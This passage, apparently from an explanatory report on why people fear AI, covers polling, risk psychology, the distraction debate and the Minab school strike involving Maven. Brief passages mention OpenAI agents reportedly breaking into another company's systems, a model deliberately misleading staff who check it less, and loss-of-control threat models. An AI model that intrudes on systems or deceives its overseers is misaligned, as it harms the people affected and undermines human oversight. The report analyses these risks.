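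But the two scales don't predict very well which AI dangers people fear most. An AI that nobody can switch off should score higher on both than a fake video, which is familiar and easy to understand. Yet misinformation ranked first in the Clearer Thinking study and superintelligence ranked thirteenth. Slovic's scales may be better at explaining why AI worries people more than, say, cars do.

High dread can be reasonable, because it makes sense to be more careful with a danger that could kill millions at once and that nobody could stop. Experts judging the risk of X-rays could check their judgments against records of past deaths, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

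### Five sources of resistance to AI

*Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools* (De Freitas, Agarwal, Schmitt and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments on why people avoid AI even when it would help them. It links this resistance to people seeing AI as opaque, unemotional, rigid, autonomous and not human. Haslam, one of the team, explains each of these perceptions for general readers in *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* (2023).

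People distrust systems whose workings they can't see, and a short explanation of how a system works can make them more willing to use it. If the explanation is too simple, though, people conclude that the system isn't capable enough for the task. This distrust is partly based on an illusion about human experts. Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge found in 2021 that people thought they understood doctors' decisions better than an algorithm's, but overestimated how well they understood the doctors' decisions.

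People also expect an unemotional machine to be bad at tasks that seem to need feeling, such as giving dating advice. Haslam notes that describing the advice as based on personality scores makes it more acceptable. People may even prefer an unemotional AI when they want medication for a sexually transmitted disease, because they don't expect it to judge them.

Because people believe AI is rigid, they think it will ignore whatever is unusual about them. Longoni, Morewedge and Andrea Bonezzi offered about 200 business students a free stress assessment by either a doctor or a computer. The students read that both were equally accurate, but 40% signed up for the doctor's assessment and only about 26% for the computer's. MIT Sloan (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which similarly found that people's choice between AI and a human depended on how capable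 they thought the AI was and whether the task called for personal treatment. They were happy to let AI forecast share prices but often wanted a human doctor.

AI autonomy bothers people because it threatens their sense of control. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. The Rutgers survey suggests that the same concern applies to important decisions. About a third of Americans would let AI assist with hiring as long as it didn't make the final decision, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide alone.

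The evidence is hardest to interpret for the last feature, that AI isn't human. Haslam compares people's resistance to AI with their tendency to value other animals less than humans, and observes that the resistance persists when a machine looks human. But a human-looking robot may also seem unemotional and rigid, and people could be resisting it for those reasons instead.

Most of these experiments measured whether people would use a particular tool, not whether they fear AI. Someone can turn down a computer's dating advice without fearing AI. Progress also affects the five features differently. As AI improves, it should seem less rigid but more autonomous, so faster progress could remove one reason for resistance and strengthen another.

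De Freitas and colleagues aim to help people accept AI that would benefit them, so they treat these reactions as obstacles. But the argument that people could lose control of AI also relies on its opacity and autonomy. A friendly explanation or a human name may make a system less frightening without making it easier to correct.

### Different fears in different countries

Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, tested a more specific explanation. They asked about 10,000 people how much they would fear AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, carer, religious worker or journalist. They also asked how much each job required traits such as fairness, warmth and sincerity, and whether AI could have them.

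People feared AI more in jobs where they thought it lacked the traits the job required. Suppose Ruth thinks a judge must be fair and sincere, and that AI could be fair but never sincere. If all she wants from a journalist is accurate reporting, she will probably fear an AI judge more than an AI journalist. This mismatch also helped predict differences between countries. Fear was relatively high in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lower in Turkey, Japan and China. India's result doesn't fit a simple contrast between a fearful West and a relaxed Asia.

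The study measured fears and beliefs at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Someone may fear AI judges because they think AI is insincere, or they may call it insincere because the idea of an AI judge frightens them. Researchers could test this by showing some participants evidence that AI has a trait such as sincerity and checking whether their fear falls.

If the mismatch does cause fear, better AI should reduce some of it. Research by Simon Friis and James Riley, described by the HBS AI Institute, supports this up to a point. It found that Americans supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI available at the time, and 58% if AI did the work better and more cheaply. But they rejected automating about 12% of occupations, such as therapy and religious leadership, however good the AI became, because they thought it would be wrong.

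### What people learn from fiction

Stories about dangerous artificial beings are much older than AI. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first published in 1920, gave the world the word "robot", and its robots take over people's work and then exterminate them. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal examined some 300 fictional and non-fictional works and found four hopes, each paired with a fear:

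| Hope | Matching fear |
| --- | --- |
| Living much longer | Losing what makes us human |
| Freedom from work | Becoming unnecessary |
| Machines that satisfy our desires | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over enemies | Machines turning on their makers |

In each pair, the hope becomes the fear if people lose control of the machine. The pairs closely resemble modern worries about jobs, companionship and rogue AI, but the resemblance alone does not show that people got those worries from films.

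For their British survey, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal described these four hopes and four fears and asked people how they felt about each. Only two of the eight, the hopes of a longer life and of an easier one, made people more excited than concerned. When asked what AI was, 25% of respondents described robots, which suggests that films had shaped many respondents' idea of AI. But in Pew's February 2026 survey, far more Americans thought first of chatbots than of robots or science fiction. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries, but chatbots may well have replaced film robots as most people's idea of AI.

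The resemblance between stories and fears doesn't show that the stories caused the fears. Factories were already replacing skilled workers when Čapek wrote his play, so it may have expressed a fear many people had anyway. To measure the influence of fiction, researchers would have to assign people at random to watch different films and question them again weeks later. Films may also make people less afraid, because a danger that resembles a film plot is easy to dismiss as science fiction.

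### Panics about earlier technologies

In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Amy Orben begins *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with this example and argues that such alarms follow a pattern. A new technology spreads among young people, and adults blame it for problems they already worry about. Politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start over instead of building on research into the previous technology, and attention shifts to a newer invention before they have reliable results.

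Worries about chatbots and lonely teenagers fit this pattern well. In an earlier version of their paper, Dong and colleagues describe a similar pattern within AI, in which people no longer find warehouse robots alarming and their fears have moved to jobs that AI hasn't yet taken over.

Critics of AI fears often mention such episodes to suggest that this one will pass too. Suppose that one new technology in ten is seriously harmful, and that people panic about 95% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. If people are panicking about a technology, the chance that it is harmful is

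$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 10.5\%$$

The panic barely changes the original 10%. If people panic about nearly every new technology, their alarm is very weak evidence that a particular one is dangerous, but it is no evidence that it is safe. The list of past panics is also selective, because it includes warnings that now sound silly, such as those about radio dramas, and leaves out early warnings that proved correct, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol.

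Orben argues that good evidence arrives too late to be useful, not that the fears are always wrong. This problem gets worse when technology changes faster. A four-year study of how a chatbot affects children may end long after they have stopped using it. Unlike the engineers who built radio sets, some of the people building AI warn that their technology might kill everyone.

### Whether ignorance causes fear

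The evidence on how much people know about AI doesn't support another common explanation, that people fear AI because they don't understand it. If this were right, people who know more about AI or use it more should be less afraid. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who said they knew more about AI were no less concerned. At the Harvard talk on AI extinction, people who already knew the arguments arrived with about the same estimates of the danger as people who didn't.

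*Why Understanding AI Doesn't Necessarily Lead People to Embrace It*, an article in Harvard Business Review, reports that the more people knew about how AI works, the less likely they were to embrace it. It suggests that AI seems magical to people who know little about it, and that the magic wears off as they learn more. Being unwilling to embrace AI isn't the same as fearing it, but if ignorance caused the fear, we would expect the opposite result.

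The Harvard talk swayed people new to the subject more easily than people familiar with it, though the newcomers weren't more afraid to begin with. Kestin and Soares report that 60% of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them, while 22% of those who had heard a great deal raised theirs. A persuasive talk by an optimist might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction.

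The evidence on whether using AI reduces fear of it is mixed. YouGov (2026) found in March that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. But in the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, close to the 50% of all adults. Daily users were more likely to say they understood the basics of AI (82%, compared with 59% overall), yet they scored only 49% on the twelve statements. Using AI seems to make people feel better informed without teaching them much about it.

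If using AI reassured people, national concern should have fallen as its use spread. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. Suppose that 60% of non-users and 40% of users have a negative view of AI, and that people who start using it come to share the views of existing users. The total with a negative view should then have fallen from 50% to

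$$0.28 \times 60\% + 0.72 \times 40\% = 45.6\%$$

Most polls showed that views of AI held steady or became more negative. Gizmodo (2026) reports a poll in which use of AI rose from 48% in December 2025 to 56% in March 2026, while 57% of respondents thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Either using AI doesn't reassure people much, or something else worried them at the same time. Many of the new users may also have had little choice. Almost a third of employed adults told Rutgers that their job requires them to use AI, and people who are required to use it may not grow to like it.

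### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, several people inside the AI companies issued warnings. Landymore reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Coxon also claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, but judged the risk from current models to be low, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading US companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

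YouGov reported that American concerns about AI were "rising quickly", based on a poll from 18 to 21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed that week's warnings. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. In the same poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing.

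The timing alone doesn't prove that the warnings frightened people. Concern had begun to rise earlier. Gallup had already found a large increase in the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good, and McClain and Park had reported growing concern among young adults in August. In September, Americans were also learning that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres.

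The warnings also can't have affected everyone in the same way. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives could hear the same researchers as liberals, but perhaps trusted them less. Or liberals may have become more worried for another reason, such as a change in their opinion of the government or of the AI companies' owners.

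The Harvard talk provides better evidence that a warning can raise people's estimates of the danger. Kestin and Soares questioned the same 89 people twice, about an hour apart. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 raised them, and an hour is too short for other news to explain much of the change. But these people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. To measure the effect of the September warnings, a pollster would have needed to question the same people before and after, and compare those who had heard the warnings with those who hadn't.

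These warnings give people some reason for concern, because insiders see unreleased models and internal test results, and someone who gives up a well-paid job over a danger probably believes in it. But AI companies employ thousands of people, so a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small. A resignation is most useful to outsiders when it comes with facts they can check.

### Whether companies use fear as advertising

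Some critics think AI companies encourage these fears because doing so is good for business. A product that might destroy the world must be very powerful, which could impress investors and customers. Talk of distant dangers might also draw attention away from present ones, or lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In the *Politico* poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public mostly believes the leaders, but some of the other 74% may have been unsure.

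OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 fits the theory. In February 2019, the company announced that it would not release the full version because people might misuse it, and the decision brought it much publicity. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode shows that caution can attract attention, but a sincerely careful company might have done the same, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI was cautious for that reason.

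The theory has trouble explaining warnings from people who aren't promoting an AI company. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that machines might eventually take control, decades before companies sold chatbots. Coxon's resignation was an attack on an AI company. Fear is also risky for the companies because it can lead the public to support stopping their work. In the same *Politico* poll, 48% of Americans agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development, and Reuters found that 73% thought AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

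A weaker version of the theory is more plausible. Company leaders may believe what they say about the danger, but say it more often or more dramatically because it also makes their products sound impressive. If no slowdown follows, they give up little by calling for one that rivals must join. Outsiders could judge their sincerity by what they do when safety is expensive, such as whether they delay profitable models and support binding rules that would apply to themselves. Even a leader with purely selfish motives might be right about the danger.

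### The psychology of complacency

None of these causes shows that the fear is mistaken, and psychology can also explain why people might worry too little. Slovic's scales suggest that familiar dangers feel smaller than they are, as X-rays did to the League of Women Voters. Someone who has chatted with an AI model daily for three years without trouble may stop thinking of AI as risky, but that experience gives no information about what a much more capable model would do. People who like using AI, or who earn their living from it, have a motive to believe that it is safe. Even people who believe in the danger may give it little attention. In Jain's poll, most of the voters who thought extinction likely didn't make AI one of their top two issues.

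In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. This habit can produce both alarm and complacency about AI, because a disaster is easy to imagine after weeks of news about rogue agents and hard to imagine after a quiet year. The economist Justin Gallagher found this kind of pattern in American flood insurance. More people buy it in the year after a flood, and then the number gradually returns to its earlier level, although the risk of flooding has not changed.

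## How the fears compare and whether they compete

People who fear AI may have different harms in mind, which vary in how soon they could happen, whether anyone could repair them, and what evidence should make people less afraid.

| Account | Where the harm starts | What must be true | How soon | Can people undo it? | What would weaken the fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amplification of human flaws | What AI copies from people | Training strengthens a flaw, and many people rely on the same few systems | Now | Often, if somebody finds the flaw | Audits showing that AI makes fewer and less widely shared mistakes than the people it replaces |
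| Misalignment and loss of control | The system's own conduct | AI outdoes people at things that bring power, pursues something unintended, and nobody stops it in time | Small incidents now; a permanent loss in years, decades or never | Small failures, yes; a permanent loss, no | More capable models that behave well even when they can't tell that anyone is checking |
| Misuse and concentration of power | Users and owners | AI helps attackers or rulers more than it helps those who resist them | Scams and hacking now; rule without human helpers later | Stolen money, sometimes; deaths, never; a dictatorship, with difficulty | Realistic trials in which AI gives attackers little help, and outside checks that owners can't remove |
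| Social disruption | Ordinary use | AI replaces work, trust or practice faster than people can rebuild them | Some signs now; mass job loss would probably take years | Partly, though a lost career may not come back | Young people's employment recovering in exposed jobs while AI use keeps growing |
| Speed and race dynamics | The pace of change | Protection takes longer to build than new abilities do, and rivals won't slow down | Now | Rivals can still agree to slow down, but can't recover lost time | Companies delaying profitable models over safety while rivals are close behind |

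Whether people can undo a harm affects how long they should wait for evidence before acting. An employer who discovers that a hiring model is biased can replace it and invite the rejected applicants back, so it may be reasonable to try the model and watch the results. Nobody could reverse the deaths from an engineered pandemic. But the worst irreversible harms haven't happened, so there is less evidence about them, and anyone who acts early runs a greater risk of adopting protections that turn out to be unnecessary.

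### Fearing both weak and powerful AI

Fears that AI is too stupid and that it is too clever can seem inconsistent, and they do depend on different levels of ability. A biased hiring model does harm because it is wrong and employers trust it anyway, whereas a system that nobody could switch off would have to be better than people at something like hacking or planning.

Both fears can be right because AI's abilities vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected test network in every attempt. Maven, the software the US military uses to find and choose targets, correctly identified only about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures come from Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times that dates from 2024 or earlier, and Maven may well have improved since. But an army could easily trust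 both a system that is better than its experts and one that is worse.

The fears can also be right at different times. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, people would still have to deal with biased hiring models and cloned voices, but probably not with a takeover. If it keeps improving, some of today's mistakes will disappear, though better AI doesn't always mean less harm, because people check it less. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its answers wrong, people leave a share *u* unchecked, and checking always catches a mistake. The share of answers that are wrong and get through is

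$$e \times u$$

If an early version of an AI system is wrong 10% of the time and staff check 95% of its answers, 0.5% of its answers are uncaught mistakes. If a later version is wrong only 1% of the time, and staff therefore check only 20% of its answers, uncaught mistakes rise to 0.8% of answers. Staff who have stopped looking for accidental mistakes are also unlikely to notice a system that deliberately misleads them. Habits that people form around weak AI could therefore make it harder to keep control of powerful AI.

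### When one fear rules out another

The fears conflict more seriously over whether AI will obey. A dictator can replace soldiers and officials with AI only if it follows orders, but people lose control of AI only if it disobeys. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes people who mainly fear AI in the hands of the wrong person or country for often assuming that somebody will be able to control it.

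Someone who doesn't know whether AI will be obedient can still fear both outcomes. Suppose there is a 70% chance that powerful AI will obey its owners. Suppose too that obedient AI has a 10% chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, and disobedient AI a 20% chance of taking over. The total danger is

$$0.7 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 13\%$$

If researchers then found a way to guarantee obedience, the chance of a takeover would fall from 6% to zero, but the chance of a dictatorship would rise from 7% to 10%. The world would be safer overall, but someone who feared only a dictatorship would have reason to worry more.

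The remedies can conflict too. For example, if governments let only a few closely supervised companies build the most powerful AI, a dangerous system would be easier to stop, but those companies and their supervisors would have more power over everyone else. According to the LessWrong post, there is much less conflict between remedies for everyday harms and remedies for extinction risk, except when they compete for limited money or when a quick fix would stop working on more capable AI. Independent testing before release, for instance, could check both whether a model discriminates and whether it would help someone build weapons, though a small regulator might be able to afford testers for only one of these.

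### How one harm leads to another

The harms described in one account can also make those in another more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI could contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, by making other dangers worse. For example, if fake videos have led people to distrust official news, a government will find it harder to persuade them to stay at home during a pandemic.

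A race between developers can lead to misuse in a similar way. Saeri and colleagues defined competition, one of the risks their experts rated most severe, partly by its tendency to make developers release unsafe and error-prone systems. Suppose a developer releases a model with weak safeguards 40% of the time when it is racing and 10% of the time when it isn't. Suppose also that criminals do serious damage with half of the weakly protected models and 5% of the others. The chance of serious damage from each new model is then

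$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 23\%$$

with a race, and

$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$$

without one. The race more than doubles the danger from criminals, although no developer wants to help them.

Better policing and computer security could reduce this danger without ending the race. If they cut the damage rate for weakly protected models from 50% to 20%, the overall chance of damage falls from 23% to 11%. These measures would do little about a model that causes harm by itself, so someone who fears loss of control has more reason to care about the race than someone who fears only scams.

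Misuse can also affect the race. After a serious AI-assisted attack, a frightened government might take over the leading companies or rush to build AI weapons of its own. It might instead agree with its rivals to slow down. Its choice would depend a lot on whom people blamed.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored harm companies were already doing. They pointed to exploited workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American and complained that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or from academics funded by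 the industry.

The journal *Nature* took the same side in a 2023 editorial, writing that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). These critics do fear AI, or at least what companies do with it, but they argue that speculation about extinction uses up the limited attention of journalists, funders and politicians.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into causal steps and questions each one. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment. The paper finds it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the resulting boom made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase hype, people wouldn't necessarily pay less attention to present harms. The paper takes more seriously the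 worry about technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. This could well distract from present harms, but executives might do it even if nobody were talking about extinction.

Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society slowly, used to accept the distraction argument but now says it was wrong. The LessWrong post quotes him distinguishing two versions, one about individuals' opinions and one about the campaigners who influence policy, and he no longer finds either convincing. He says that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners for AI ethics and for AI safety have often benefited from each other's efforts, despite being generally unwilling to work together. This is one observer's impression, though he has no obvious wish to defend talk of extinction.

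The post then makes the opposite accusation, that concerns about AI ethics have made "safety" such an unpopular word in Washington that officials won't listen to warnings about extinction, but it gives no measurements to support this. A reader comments that evidence against one kind of distraction isn't evidence against the other.

### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim as it applies to individuals' opinions. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

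One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

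Reading about extinction changed the average ratings by these amounts:

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

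Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They applied a stricter standard than the usual 5% level, because testing 69 false hypotheses at that level would still produce about three or four apparent effects by chance. In the table, only the two increases in the first row and the 0.18 below them met the stricter standard. People who read about extinction therefore thought AI was more capable of causing it and, if anything, more capable of causing present harm too.

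Only the drop of 0.42 supports the critics. It narrowly missed the stricter standard and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The published significance level implies a plausible range for the third experiment from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. That range is consistent with a small distraction effect but not a large one, at least straight after reading.

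Participants in the paper's study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of both about equally. As the LessWrong post observes, this may show only that people think extinction is less likely. The paper's summary overstates this by calling people "much more concerned" about immediate risks.

Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another. Travis M. found that worries about different AI dangers tend to go together, so a frightening headline might raise several ratings at once. A stricter test would have made people divide a fixed budget between the harms. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the harms by impact and to sign a petition for responsible AI. In the second experiment, they also asked about support for AI policies. The main article gives no results for these questions.

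Even a perfect experiment of this kind couldn't settle the critics' complaint about institutions. Ruth can worry about both fake news and extinction, but a foundation can't spend the same $10 million on both, and a parliament has time for only so many bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It accepts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling who gets funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

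Researchers could investigate whether the fears compete by following grants, hearings and laws over several years. Critics who say they do would have a much stronger case if money for studying discrimination fell where interest in extinction grew fastest. If both grew together, their case would be weaker, though research on discrimination might have received more money without the competition.

### The strike on a school in Minab

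On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. An Iranian prosecutor gave the total as 156. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

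American forces were using Maven, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield, as the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

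Press reports largely agree that the military relied on old intelligence. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, but reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's targeting software.

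The reports differ more about AI's role. Semafor's sources blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly lists reliance on Palantir's system as one cause, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. These claims can all be true, since the strike may have required both an old record and a reviewer who trusted it. Many come from unnamed officials, and several outlets repeat one another's reporting, so the number of articles makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

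Each account of AI's danger would need different facts to explain the strike. If AI amplified a human error, Maven must have made the old record more convincing than an ordinary database would have, or carried it into more decisions. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often cause such deaths, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing military tasks.

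Calling the strike a loss of control would require evidence that Maven pursued something its users didn't intend, or that they couldn't stop it. None of these reports alleges that Maven did so, and the ignored warnings suggest that people could have prevented the strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. But human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has no time to question the software, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets.

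The strike would count as misuse only if somebody used AI to attack the building knowing it was a school. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately after the strike that it had hit the school site, but this doesn't show what anyone knew beforehand. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but an indiscriminate attack can be a war crime even if nobody intended to kill children. Concentration of power would be part of the explanation if AI had replaced people who might have objected. The reported staff cuts may have removed such people, but the Pentagon could have made those cuts without AI.

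If the cause was ordinary overreliance, a form of social disruption, reviewers must have checked less carefully because they were used to trusting Maven. Investigators could test this by comparing how often reviewers catch planted errors with and without the software. Maven's poor record at recognising objects may be irrelevant, since the reported mistake was in the information about the building, not in how an image was read.

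A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't prove that speed was to blame. If 50 teams worked at once, each had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. The speed account is also about how fast AI develops, not how fast an army fires missiles. Supporting it would require evidence that the military adopted Maven before preparing people to use it safely, perhaps for fear of falling behind a rival. Armies also make terrible mistakes in a hurry without AI, as when the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people.

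Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November the company was emphasising the protection of civilians. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Neither company's reply rules out overreliance, because software can work as designed and still lead people to trust an old record.

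The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Some targeting experts think an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag errors for people to review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Such a comparison might have flagged the school. But if officials did ignore earlier warnings, more warnings won't help unless somebody has the time and authority to act on them.

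An official quoted by Egypt Independent said investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that failures going back years had caused the delay since then. The Pentagon still hadn't published the findings by 26 November, so outsiders can't confirm whether Maven proposed the site or only displayed a target that people had already listed, what the reviewer saw and how long they had to decide, or who dismissed the warnings.
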